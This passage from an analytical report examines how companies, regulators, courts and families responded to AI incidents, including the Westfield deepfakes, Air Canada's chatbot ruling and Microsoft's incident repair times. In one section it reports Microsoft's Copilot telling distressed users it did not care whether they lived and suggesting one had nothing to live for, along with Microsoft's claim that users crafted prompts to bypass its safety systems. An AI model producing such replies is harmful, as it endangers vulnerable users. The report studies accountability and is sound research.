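The figure counts incidents in which at least two actors took the same kind of action, such as a newspaper and a regulator both investigating, even if neither knew what the other was doing. It leaves out incidents in which each actor did something different, even if their actions were connected. In one of the study's own examples, the Dutch data protection authority investigated how TikTok handled children's data, and Consumentenbond, a consumer organisation, filed a claim for €1.5 billion. The authority then fined TikTok €750,000 for not having a privacy notice in Dutch, and TikTok added one and tightened its settings for teenagers. The fine apparently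 led to TikTok's change, but on these facts the case would fall outside the 29% because the regulator, the advocacy group and the company each took a different kind of action.

The number is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The researchers report that more than one kind of actor investigated in 127 incidents. But the investigations by each kind of actor add up to only about 400, some 45 more than the 357 incidents that had an investigation, so at most about 45 incidents can have had a second kind of investigator. The same calculation for all ten actions, including statements, gives a maximum of about 170 incidents (16%), rather than the reported 304 (29%). Perhaps the team counted two organisations of the same kind, such as two regulators, as separate actors. Until somebody explains the difference, the 29% figure is best left out of arguments about how well institutions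 cooperate.

### The Westfield school deepfakes

The AIID's Incident 597, from Westfield, New Jersey, involved parents, a school, the police, journalists, lawyers and legislators. The makers of the AI tool were almost entirely absent for two years.

According to a later lawsuit, in the summer of 2023 a boy at Westfield High School copied photographs of several girls from social media, used an AI app to turn them into explicit fake images, and shared these with schoolmates through Snapchat. Singer (2024) reports in *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* that some girls told administrators in October. The school questioned some of the boys and notified the police. The principal emailed parents that the situation had led to "widespread misinformation", but also called the incident very serious and said the school believed the images were gone and no longer in circulation.

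Many parents were dissatisfied. The first response Richards and colleagues found in the AIID's reports was a letter from one parent urging others to get in touch and demand more. A group of parents then wrote their own account of their dealings with the school. Parents also asked for lessons to teach students about the misuse of AI. They expected the school to act even though the boy had made the images during the holidays, when he was outside its direct jurisdiction.

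The school district said it had provided group counselling and was drawing up guidelines on the use of AI. Dorota Mani, whose 14-year-old daughter Francesca was one of the girls in the images, said administrators had told her they suspended the accused boy for one or two days. The district would not discuss discipline, citing student confidentiality. Five months later, Mani told the school board that parents had still not received an official report.

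Mani also went to the police, she told CBS News, and they opened an investigation. TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024) explains why it stalled. In January 2024 the police told another victim's family that they could not pursue charges. The boy and other potential witnesses had refused to talk or hand over their devices, and the police could not use what the school had found. Westfield's mayor and police chief had explained that a court would not admit interviews that school staff had conducted without a parent or lawyer present.

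This second family sued the boy and his parents for compensation. In their complaint, they also alleged that the police had never established how far the images had spread or whether anyone still had copies. If so, nobody had independently confirmed the assurance in the principal's email. The girl's lawyer, Shane Vogt, told the news site Indicator in October 2025 that his client had at first only wanted to know what had happened and which images existed. But this was hard to find out through the lawsuit, because the claims involved child pornography laws and people invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

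Legislators were the most visibly active, though they had begun before the case became public. In WHYY's *Teen girls are being victimized by deepfake nudes*, the New Jersey state senator Kristin Corrado said she had introduced a bill against deepfake pornography earlier in 2023, after reading an article about it. The bill had stalled for some months, and she thought the attention to Westfield would help it pass. A federal bill was already before Congress when the first news reports appeared. The Westfield case therefore probably sped up legislation more than it started it, although the Guardian's *‘Staying silent? Not an option’* (2024) describes a New Jersey bill, possibly a separate one, that lawmakers introduced after the case. The Manis campaigned in Washington and New Jersey, and lawmakers in both places cited them as a reason to act.

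They eventually got much of what they wanted. According to a 2026 report by the radio station New Jersey 101.5, making or distributing AI-generated intimate images without consent has been a crime in New Jersey since 2025, punishable by prison and a fine of up to $30,000. Also in 2025, Francesca Mani attended the White House signing of the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent. But neither law applies to conduct in 2023, and none of the Westfield boys ever faced charges. None of these accounts mentions compensation for the girls.

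Similar cases elsewhere went very differently. With no established procedure to follow, schools' responses depended largely on who was in charge. At a middle school in Beverly Hills, California, administrators who learned of deepfakes in February 2024 contacted the police and promptly wrote to all parents, staff, and middle and high school students in the district. Two weeks later, the school board approved the expulsion of five students. At a high school in Issaquah, near Seattle, a detective asked an assistant principal why the school had not reported explicit images of 14- and 15-year-old girls. She asked what she was supposed to report, according to the police report that Singer obtained. The district later said its lawyers had advised that it did not have to report fake images to the police.

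### The makers of the tool

Nobody has proved which app the boy in Westfield used. The lawsuit against him suggested it was ClothOff, one of the best-known "nudify" apps, and the AI Incident Database lists ClothOff as an alleged system. ClothOff denied this to the Guardian and suggested that a competitor might have been responsible, but offered no evidence. The newspaper spent six months investigating who ran the app and traced its origins to Belarus and Russia. The AIAAIC study would have counted ClothOff's denial as a statement, but it gave the families nothing to act on.

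In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey, apparently the same girl who had sued the boy, sued ClothOff's alleged owner, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. The complaint also names two people in Minsk as the app's developers. Indicator points out that the defendants' locations make it hard even to serve them with court papers, let alone hold them accountable. The suit asks the court to have the website taken down and its content erased. ClothOff has said that its service cannot produce sexual images of children and blocks attempts to do so. The family was still pursuing the case when New Jersey 101.5 reported on it in 2026.

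Until recently, people who sued over such images mostly targeted whoever had made or shared them. One exception is the San Francisco City Attorney's case against 16 websites. More plaintiffs are now taking this approach. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that new plaintiffs have joined a class action against SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and Stability AI. They allege that people used the companies' tools to make explicit images of them as children. Those plaintiffs know which companies to sue, but Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* describes a case in which families are suing a Pennsylvania private school and several still unnamed AI companies over images of at least 59 girls.

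Governments can also act against websites without waiting for the owners to appear in court. In June 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced that, with help from France, it had seized domain names used to publish fake nude images of famous women. A seizure can stop some of the harm quickly, but by itself it does not compensate anyone or stop the owners from opening another site.

### Rite Aid and the Detroit police

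Regulators and courts have an easier task when a known organisation is using the system. In one case from the AIAAIC study, Xiao and colleagues report that the FTC banned the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and ordered new privacy and oversight measures. Because Rite Aid was an identifiable company within the FTC's jurisdiction, the FTC could stop it from using the technology regardless of who had built it.

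The ban went well beyond an apology because Rite Aid had to stop doing what had caused the complaint. But it applied only to Rite Aid, not to other shops with similar systems, and neither the ban nor the oversight measures compensated shoppers. The study accurately classifies the case as a penalty, though the ban also worked like a temporary discontinuation.

The Detroit police changed their rules for facial recognition after three false arrests and one successful lawsuit, according to Richards and colleagues. The pressure came largely from a person who had been harmed. The police promised more safeguards but continued to stress the technology's benefits. The lawsuit led to a change that could protect other people, which few of the lawsuits in the AIAAIC study had yet achieved.

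The changes in Detroit were weaker than the ban on Rite Aid in one respect, because the police could still use facial recognition. Whether the changes were enough depends on how officers apply the new rules. Judging that requires later figures on searches, mistaken matches and arrests, not just a news report about the policy. Neither incident database has a standard field for such figures, so a case can look resolved in the records once the organisation has announced a change.

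Detroit also reached this point only after three mistaken arrests. Counting actions hides this kind of delay, because a policy change after the third failure counts the same as one after the first.

### Are the responses mostly symbolic?

Xiao and colleagues think that most responses to AI harm are symbolic. They judge the responses by three kinds of justice: punitive, which requires consequences for the wrongdoer; restorative, which repairs the harm to the victims; and transformative, which changes the conditions that made the harm possible. They find that penalties are uncommon, compensation is even rarer, and most reforms affect one company without changing its incentives, while victims rarely have a say in these responses.

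They add that even a formal reform can be ineffective. New York City, for instance, requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and to publish audits of it, but does not require them to correct any discrimination the audits reveal.

Some of the study's own evidence suggests that "mostly symbolic" is too strong, although statements are much more common than compensation. The researchers themselves had found some tangible result in 671 incidents, 63% of the total. By the model's count, at most 45% of incidents led to remedy or reform, and that assumes none led to both. The other 190 or so incidents with a tangible result presumably had a consequential investigation and nothing further, or a repair that the model missed. The study places investigations among the early steps, along with lawsuits, but an investigation that forces a company to hand over its records is hardly symbolic,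 even if no fine follows.

The researchers acknowledge that organisations may also change their systems without disclosing it. A company that corrects a model has little reason to announce it, especially if it fears a lawsuit. The 112 design changes are therefore a minimum, and the true number is unknown.

Other outcomes take time, and few of the lawsuits in the study had finished when its data ended in December 2024. One was Megan Garcia's suit against the chatbot company Character AI over the death of her teenage son. According to Temple Law, whose students had worked on the case, it later survived the defendants' attempts to have it dismissed and moved on to the exchange of evidence. In the study it counts as a legal action, and any compensation would have come too late to appear. Older incidents should therefore have more remedies than recent ones, but the study does not include a breakdown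 by year that would show how much this matters.

In some incidents no repair was due, because critics are sometimes wrong. If Moodbeam was right that its product helped remote staff, the company had no reason to recall it. In other cases an offensive output may have embarrassed the company without causing anyone a loss that money could compensate for. A fairer measure would take only the incidents in which identifiable people suffered real harm and count how many of those people received any remedy. No one has yet produced that figure from the AIAAIC data.

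These replies are more convincing for remediation than for redress. A private correction to a facial recognition system may well protect the next person, but it does nothing for someone police have already wrongly arrested. Confidential settlements could account for some of the missing compensation, and it is impossible to say how many there were. But for compensation to have followed even half of the 1,060 incidents, the study would need to have missed payments in 465 of them, about seven times as many as it found.

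## Is it clear who is responsible, and does that bring a response?

Most incident records name at least one company or person behind the failed system, but there is no good evidence that this makes a response more likely. Even with a name on record, it may be unclear who was responsible, because the developer and the deployer may blame each other or the user. A company that accepts responsibility may also have had nobody whose job was to prevent or repair the failure. News reports sometimes mention disputes over blame but hardly ever identify who was responsible for the system within the company, so most of the evidence on that comes from audits and surveys.

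### How often the records name somebody

Richards and colleagues found that both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% (about 688) of the AIID's 962 incidents. They were the same organisation in almost 45% of all incidents (about 433), as when a Tesla crashes in Autopilot mode or TikTok's feed promotes false claims about a war, and different organisations in about 255. Only one of the two was known in about 184 incidents, and neither was known in about 90 (9.4%).

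"Known" here means only that an editor had entered a usable name based on an allegation in the press. The researchers reclassified entries such as "unknown-hacker" as unknown, but a fraudster named in the news could still count as a known deployer.

About 80% of the incidents with neither party known involved deepfakes. In one, scammers posing as Brad Pitt allegedly convinced a French interior decorator over 18 months that she was in a relationship with the actor, and obtained $850,000 from her. Social media platforms make the people behind deepfakes harder to trace, because anyone can post one under a pseudonym without stating its source. Richards and colleagues point out that the public debate about deepfakes focused on punishing the perpetrators and largely ignored the platforms' role.

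How easily victims can identify the developer also depends on how they encountered the system. People harmed as users are often dealing with a single company that both built and runs the product. Other people encounter an AI system while doing something else, such as applying for a job or visiting a shop. In these cases, the developer was a third party in 25% of incidents and unidentifiable in 32%. For example, a rejected job applicant may know who the employer is but not who developed the software that screened the applications.

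More recent data suggest that unidentified parties are a larger problem than the AIID's 9.4% implies. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three main databases in 2026 and classed 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents as misuse by malicious actors. For 1,706 of these (45%), nobody had named an organisation that provided or deployed the AI system. Those cases alone make up 19% of the merged set. Part of the difference arises because the study did not count private users as deployers. It also drew most of its incidents from the OECD monitor, which may contain a different mix of events.

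The same study roughly measures how hard it is to identify each party. Two language models independently read a 10% sample of the incidents, and the researchers compared their answers using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across three runs, the models scored 0.86 to 0.92 for developers but 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. It is usually clear who made Gemini or a Tesla, but deciding who was "using" a company's chatbot when a hacker exploits it takes more judgement.

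The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers* lists the developer as unknown in almost half of AIID incidents, compared with at most 28.5% in the count by Richards and colleagues. The MIT figure is undated, and the two teams may have handled vague entries differently, so the gap does not prove that identification has become worse.

### Does a named company respond more often?

Richards and colleagues conclude that knowing who is responsible does not make a response more likely, and may make it less likely. They compare the 48 incidents that had a tagged response with the database as a whole. A single organisation had built and deployed the system in 33% of the 48, compared with 45% of all incidents. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 29% of the 48, compared with 9.4% of all incidents. The table gives approximate response rates calculated from these shares.

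| Developer and deployer | Incidents | With a tagged response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same organisation | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| Different, or only one known | 439 | 18 | 4% |
| Neither known | 90 | 14 | 16% |
| All incidents | 962 | 48 | 5% |

Incidents with no known culprit received responses about four times as often as incidents with one obvious company (16% against 4%), but the tagged reports for the first group, which includes the Westfield school case, describe what victims, their families and legislators did. After an advertisement used a deepfake of Tom Hanks, for instance, the recorded response was the actor's own, about making a performer's face and voice their intellectual property. The 16% therefore measures how often other people responded, and comparing it with the 4% does not show anything about how companies behave.

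Leaving out those 14 incidents also removes most of the apparent shortfall in responses where one organisation had both roles. Of the 433 such incidents that remain, 16 drew a response (3.7%), compared with 18 of the 439 other incidents with at least one known party (4.1%). With so few responses, that difference could easily be chance.

Counting only official responses doesn't make the comparison reliable, because there were only five. Two of them concerned systems built and deployed by the same company, Microsoft's Tay and Google's Gemini. Knightscope's concerned a robot whose developer and deployer the study lists as different. All five come from incidents with a known party, but that is true by definition, so it doesn't show that knowing who is responsible brings a response.

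The study is more persuasive on a weaker point, that knowing the party involved is not enough to produce a response. A government body deployed the system in 37% (about 94) of the incidents where the developer and deployer were known but different. A third of these concerned the police, and seven concerned ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. In one case, a Black man in Chicago spent nearly a year in detention before prosecutors dropped the murder case against him for lack of evidence. Yet the researchers found only one tagged response among all the government incidents, an account of Detroit's new rules on facial recognition that the editors had attached to two incidents.

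Some of that silence could come from how the AIID collects its material. A small team of editors submitted many of the reports about police, and they may not have looked for statements by the departments. But a wrongful detention is a serious harm with an identifiable police force and supplier, so uncertainty about whom to ask is unlikely to explain why the records contain so few answers.

Outside pressure may matter more for getting a response than knowing who is responsible. Among incidents with a response, Richards and colleagues found seven in which one organisation had both roles and users were harmed. In three, public authorities had held the company to account, partly under existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the company mostly acknowledged the problem or temporarily switched off a feature. This fits the AIAAIC study's observation that companies tend to speak when the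 media, lawyers or the public press them. But because all seven incidents had a response, they can't show how much pressure raises the chance of getting one.

### Do harmed organisations get better answers than users?

Richards and colleagues also suggest that organisations receive more substantial responses than individual users because they have more power. They call the evidence tentative, and it rests mainly on two Microsoft incidents. The company published a blog post after Tay exposed Twitter users to abuse, but opened an inquiry after the other incident harmed a newspaper.

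In October 2023, Microsoft's news service carried a *Guardian* article about Lilie James, a 21-year-old woman found dead at a school in Australia, and displayed beside it an AI-generated poll asking readers to guess how she had died. Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023) reports that readers assumed the newspaper and the article's author were responsible for the poll and attacked them in the comments.

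Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asking the company to add a note taking full responsibility for the poll and to promise not to use experimental AI alongside *Guardian* journalism without permission. The publisher had already asked Microsoft not to do this. The next day, Microsoft told Axios that the poll should not have appeared, that the company had switched off automatic polls on all news articles, and that it was investigating the cause.

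Microsoft's response was quick and practical, and switching off every poll went further than removing one. But Microsoft gave its statement to a journalist after the complaint, so the acknowledgement was indirect. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 612* lists 17 reports, two of them tagged as responses. Its summary adds that Microsoft revised its AI content policies, but gives no findings from the inquiry. After Tay, Microsoft had at least apologised in public and offered a partial explanation, so it is debatable which response was fuller.

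The record also lists two harmed parties, *The Guardian* and Lilie James's family. If Microsoft's inquiry was a response to harm, it was a response to harm to private individuals as well as to an organisation. The newspaper's complaint most likely prompted the inquiry, but its being an organisation may have mattered less than its connections and audience. *The Guardian* licensed its journalism to Microsoft, its chief executive could write directly to Microsoft's president, and it could tell millions of people about the dispute.

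Microsoft has also investigated complaints from individual users. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes several disturbing replies from the company's Copilot chatbot. It told a user who reported having post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether they lived or died. When Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked whether he should end his life, it first offered encouragement but then suggested that he might have nothing to live for.

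Microsoft investigated the reports and strengthened its safety filters. It said the replies came from a small number of prompts that people had "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". Fraser denied doing anything sneaky. Unlike in the poll case, Microsoft announced a conclusion, though it blamed its users.

This weakens the claim that only organisations get an inquiry. Companies may still be more willing to accept fault when an organisation complains, but the nature of the failures could also explain that. Microsoft itself had placed the poll beside the article, without any prompt from *The Guardian*, so it had no user to blame, whereas Tay and Copilot failed after people had typed something.

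One organisation and a handful of user cases are too few to separate these explanations. A better test would compare how the same company responded to different kinds of victim, ideally after similar failures. This is feasible because Allmendinger and colleagues have already labelled each of their 9,001 incidents by whether it harmed an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

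Responsibility can remain in dispute even when everyone knows which company was involved. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a useful example because it records what the airline told its customer and what it later argued.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. But its answer linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied for a partial refund within a week, but Air Canada refused.

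In February 2023, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the page with the correct policy, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. At this stage, Air Canada appeared to accept that it should fix the error, but not that it owed a refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from one of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, noted that the airline did not explain why. He wrote that it was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The ruling does not attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline.

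He rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, so he ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

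The ruling is clear that a deployer cannot disown what its chatbot tells a customer. Its legal weight is modest because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so it is unclear from the ruling whether an outside developer had supplied it or how the two companies might have shared the blame.

The Air Canada ruling does not identify who at the airline was supposed to check the chatbot's answers against its policy. An employee had recorded the error, but the ruling does not identify a person or team responsible for correcting it. Even a detailed legal decision can establish that an organisation was responsible without showing who within it was responsible.

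The case also shows that a count of company statements can leave out what a company did next. The AIAAIC study cites Air Canada as a company that acknowledged a problem and promised to update its system. According to the ruling, the airline made such an acknowledgement in an email to the customer, then contested the claim for a year. The coded statement alone makes the airline seem more accommodating than it was.

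### When the chatbot runs on another company's model

Many businesses now build products on large language models from a few big developers. Richards and colleagues suspect this makes it easier for the developers to avoid answering for failures. One of their examples is *Nothing, Forever*, an AI-generated sitcom that the streaming platform Twitch temporarily banned after a transphobic and homophobic comedy segment. They found no responses in incidents where a third party had deployed a large developer's language model, whereas Microsoft and Google had both made public statements about chatbots they had deployed themselves.

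The suspicion is reasonable, but this is weak evidence for it. Editors tagged a response in only about 4% of incidents with a known party. At that rate, we would expect about one response in 25 incidents, so finding none means little unless the study's group was large. The study does not give the group's size.

The study's appendix also partly conflicts with the claim. Its list of incidents that drew a response and had a different developer and deployer includes Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which relied on OpenAI's technology, and a lawyer's use of ChatGPT that put false case law before a court. In the Bing case, Microsoft published a blog post about new safeguards. In the ChatGPT case, the appendix notes only that the courts discovered the problem. These entries are compatible with model suppliers staying silent, but not with a complete absence of responses when one company or person deploys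 another's model.

Incident records may also leave out the supplier. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, they normally counted only companies that had provided or deployed the whole system. As a check, they also included companies that had supplied a component, such as the underlying model, but this raised the number of matched incidents only from 1,901 to 1,954.

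Model suppliers may be involved often despite the small increase. The matching excluded OpenAI because it was private, but OpenAI is linked to more incidents in the merged data than any company in the filings study except Alphabet. A news story about a shop's rude chatbot may also never mention whose model it uses, so readers of the database won't notice if the supplier failed to respond.

Disputes over driver assistance systems differ because the third party is the person in the car. Researchers have criticised the tendency to blame human operators for the failures of automated systems they barely control. But Richards and colleagues found that when Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, some journalists blamed the company. One asked why Tesla could sell a system it admitted was still a test version. Drivers were no easier to identify in these crashes than in others. Perhaps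 repeated collisions with large, stationary and brightly lit vehicles made driver error a less convincing explanation.

### Who owns a failure inside the organisation?

The best recent evidence on who is responsible for AI failures within organisations comes from ISACA, an association for IT audit, security and governance professionals. ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports on a survey that asked more than 3,400 of these professionals worldwide who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error in their organisation.

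The most common answer was the board or executives, given by 28%. Another 18% named the chief information or technology officer, and 13% named the chief information security officer. One in five did not know, and that share was the same among the 681 European respondents, according to the technology news site Compare the Cloud.

A respondent who doesn't know the owner may work for an organisation that has one, so the poll does not show that 20% of organisations lack one. There is also no sign that the respondents were a representative sample, and ISACA sells training and qualifications in AI governance, which gives it a reason to publicise gaps. But auditors and security staff are the people one would expect to know, and an owner they cannot identify will be of limited use in an emergency.

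The 28% who named the board or executives are not necessarily reassuring either, because a board can be answerable for everything a company does without anyone having the authority to switch off a particular chatbot outside working hours. ISACA stresses that a real incident calls for clear ownership and decision authority, along with tested procedures, which an acceptable-use policy does not supply.

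Its other results suggest that such arrangements are often missing or not well known. In the preview, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) adds that 39% did not know whether there was a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. Formal policies are spreading faster, with 38% of organisations having a comprehensive one in 2026, up from 28% the year before.

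Government audits cover far fewer organisations but rely on documents as well as people's impressions. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) found that the tax office, which had 43 AI models of its own in operation in May 2024, had not clearly defined who was responsible for AI across the organisation. It also found that responsibilities for individual models and systems were sometimes unclear.

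The details are less damning than that summary. For the 14 models it had most recently built and deployed, the tax office had largely defined roles and responsibilities during the design stage. But the auditors found no evidence that anyone regularly monitored the models' performance once they were in use. People can know who is building a model and still be unsure who must notice when it goes wrong. That gap matters here because incident databases cover failures of deployed systems.

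In November 2024, the tax office made its chief data officer the accountable official under a new government policy. The auditors still recommended that the office define responsibilities for each model and system, and the office agreed. A single senior official gives outsiders someone to question, but probably can't run 43 models alone.

An organisation also needs to know which systems it has before it can assign owners to them. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined AI in ten large New South Wales government agencies. All ten kept a register of their AI systems, but four of the registers listed only uses that had gone through the state's formal assessment. Half the agencies had not fully incorporated AI risks into their existing governance. *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, in the trade publication IDM, reports that only one of the ten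 had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts.

That last figure links internal ownership to disputes between developers and deployers. If a contract does not specify who must test a system, report its errors or correct them, an agency and its supplier may have to settle this after someone has been harmed. The audit did not examine any such dispute, and ordinary contract terms may already assign some of these duties.

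Ontario's Document Verification Service uses facial recognition to confirm the identity of people registering for online government services. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found gaps in the supplier's reports on its own tests that the responsible ministry did not address. If the service later rejects some groups of people more often than others, responsibility could be unclear, because the ministry could point to the supplier's tests and the supplier could reply that the ministry had accepted them.

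## How long does a response or a fix take?

Public incident databases cannot show how long a typical AI failure takes to fix, because most of their records give the date of the failure but not the date it ended. Companies that run AI systems do record repair times. In one Microsoft service, three quarters of the serious incidents ended within about 32 hours in one month and 49 hours in the next, but most of these were technical faults such as time-outs. For injuries, discrimination and wrongful decisions, the best evidence comes from a few well-documented cases. In the most fully documented case, a robotaxi crash in San Francisco, the company made a public statement within hours and stopped its driverless cars more than three weeks later.

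### Seven points in time

A repair time depends on which two points it is measured between. An incident has at least seven points that someone might want to date, and the time from the first to each of the others is a separate measure.

| Point | What happens | Can a news-based record date it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start of harm | The failure first affects somebody | Often for a crash, rarely for a biased system in daily use |
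| Detection | Someone at the developer or deployer notices | Seldom, unless internal records come out later |
| Publication | The first public report appears | Usually to the day |
| First response | The responsible party comments | Usually, if it comments in public |
| Containment | The harm stops, for example because staff switch the system off | Sometimes, if there is an announcement |
| Lasting fix | A change keeps the failure from recurring | Seldom; the news often gives only the date of a promise |
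| Redress | The people harmed receive compensation or a corrected decision | Yes after a public ruling, seldom after a private settlement |

Remediation can mean containment or a lasting fix, and the two may be months apart. For example, when Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, it stopped the faulty pictures without fixing the cause.

The points do not always come in this order, either. In one case that Allmendinger and colleagues describe, redress came before containment. An Illinois lawsuit over the damage that Facebook's face recognition had done to people's privacy ended in a court-approved settlement of $650 million, but Meta kept the system running for another eight months, until November 2021. A study that used a fixed sequence would have to record a negative delay or drop the case.

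### The 117-day lag

The only large-scale figure on timing measures the gap between the start of harm and the date under which a database lists the incident. Where both dates were known, Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days. The middle half of the gaps ranged from 5 to 485 days, and a quarter of all the gaps were longer than about 16 months.

This gap measures a delay in recording, and it would be the same whether a company fixed its system on the second day or never. AIID editors prefer to list the date of the event itself rather than the day they created the record. AIAAIC gives only a month or a year, so the researchers looked for the earliest dated news report that the record cited from that period. This let them refine 528 of 929 dates.

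The median of 117 days is also inexact, because some start dates are imprecise and more than half are missing. When the sources gave only a month or a year for the start of harm, the researchers used the first day of that period. A harm that began in December 2023, but that the sources place only "in 2023", is therefore recorded as starting eleven months too early, which makes the median too high. Only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents had a start date at all. The rest probably include many slow harms that took a long time to surface, since a crash is much easier to date than a hiring tool that gradually turns away the wrong people. Leaving those incidents out probably makes the median too low, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

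The figure is still a useful warning to anyone calculating response times from a database. Suppose a company corrects a fault 60 days after it first hurts someone, but the database dates the incident by a news story published on day 117. The calculated response time would be minus 57 days. Even a shorter delay between the harm and the listed date would make the company look faster than it was.

### Repair times inside Microsoft

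An operator can measure response and fix times much better with its own logs. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents in a Microsoft service that performs inference, or runs trained AI models to answer customers' requests. All three worked at Microsoft. They took each incident's times from the company's incident management system and compared them with engineers' written reviews and the service's logs.

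The study measures three durations. Time to detection runs from the onset of the problem until someone or something notices it. Time to diagnosis runs from detection until the team finds the cause. Time to mitigation runs from the onset until the service has recovered. In April 2025, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate. In May, this 75th percentile rose to about 49 hours, which the researchers attribute to the effort that manual work required.

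Automatic monitoring caught 115 of the 156 incidents (74%) before a customer reported them. What happened next varied a good deal:

| How the incident ended | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Staff only watched, or took no action | 75 |
| Engineers changed code or settings (a "hotfix") | 44 |
| Staff added computing capacity | 15 |
| Staff or software restarted machines | 14 |
| The service sent traffic elsewhere | 7 |
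| Staff deleted the faulty installation | 1 |

The study's mitigation times mostly measure how long it took to contain a failure. In nearly half the cases, "mitigation" meant that a temporary fault had passed. Restarting a machine or moving traffic also restores the service without necessarily removing the cause. The hotfixes come closest to a lasting fix, and they took the longest because engineers had to test each change before relying on it.

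Microsoft could also check whether a change had worked, using data of a kind that no news-based database contains. After engineers changed how the service kept long connections open, the share of one customer's requests that ended in a particular time-out error fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March.

The figures come from one company, Microsoft, which keeps the raw data confidential, and they leave out its milder incidents. More importantly, few of these events would enter the AIID. About 60% were failures of the software that runs the models, mostly time-outs and exhausted resources, and a delayed answer seldom counts as harm under the databases' definitions. The 49 hours and the 117 days measure different intervals for different kinds of events, so they don't show that companies repair their systems long before the public hears of a failure.

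### Why outages end sooner

Part of the difference between outages and other failures is how people find out about them. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers 36 failures drawn from court papers, regulatory filings, company reviews, research papers and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and people learned of the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection was 72 hours.

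| Type of failure | Incidents | No alert | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Integration with other software or data | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance, such as leaked personal data | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Model drift, an unannounced change in a model's output | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |
| Evaluation, where the tests or monitors are themselves at fault | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |

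The order is plausible, but the numbers are rough. There were only four infrastructure failures, and the 100% for evaluation failures follows from how Bajaj defines them. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer agreed on the type of failure in all 20 sampled cases, but that does not confirm the detection times.

Those times also conflict with the paper's definition of a "silent" failure as one that people discover weeks to months later. If all 19 silent failures (53% of the 36) had taken weeks to discover, the median for the whole set would be at least a week, but it is three days. Presumably the label mainly reflects how people found the failure, and many "silent" failures were discovered within days. The 53% is therefore a more reliable measure of missing alarms than of long delays.

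It makes sense that alarms are missing for wrongful decisions. An overloaded server returns error codes that a monitor can count, but a benefits system that wrongly accuses a family of fraud has completed its task without a software error. The family knows only its own case. Somebody has to compare many decisions to discover that a system treats one group worse than another, and often only the deployer has the data. Bajaj includes an extreme example, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, introduced in 1999. Its false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices, while the Post Office treated the system's output as true for years. Horizon was conventional software that most people would not call AI, but the same thing can happen wherever an organisation uses a system's own output to check the system.

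After detection, wrongful decisions are also harder to repair than outages. Restarting a server restores service, but after correcting a discriminatory system someone must still find the people it turned down and reopen each case. The operator may also dispute that anything went wrong, which rarely happens with a server error. Air Canada, for example, contested a claim from a customer who had used its chatbot for a year. Operators also have less financial reason to act quickly, because a wrongly rejected applicant usually costs them nothing unless there is a complaint or a lawsuit, while an outage costs them money from the first minute.

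These reasons are fairly convincing, though Bajaj's data cover detection and cannot show how much longer the repair takes. Epic's revision of its sepsis model took at least ten months, but some technical faults are also slow to fix. A slowdown in Amazon's Alexa assistant, one of Bajaj's infrastructure cases, took 11 days to reverse. The most important factor is probably whether the operator has something safe to go back to. A company with a working earlier version can reinstall it in hours, but an agency that has relied on a faulty risk score from the beginning has no earlier version to restore.

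### The Cruise crash

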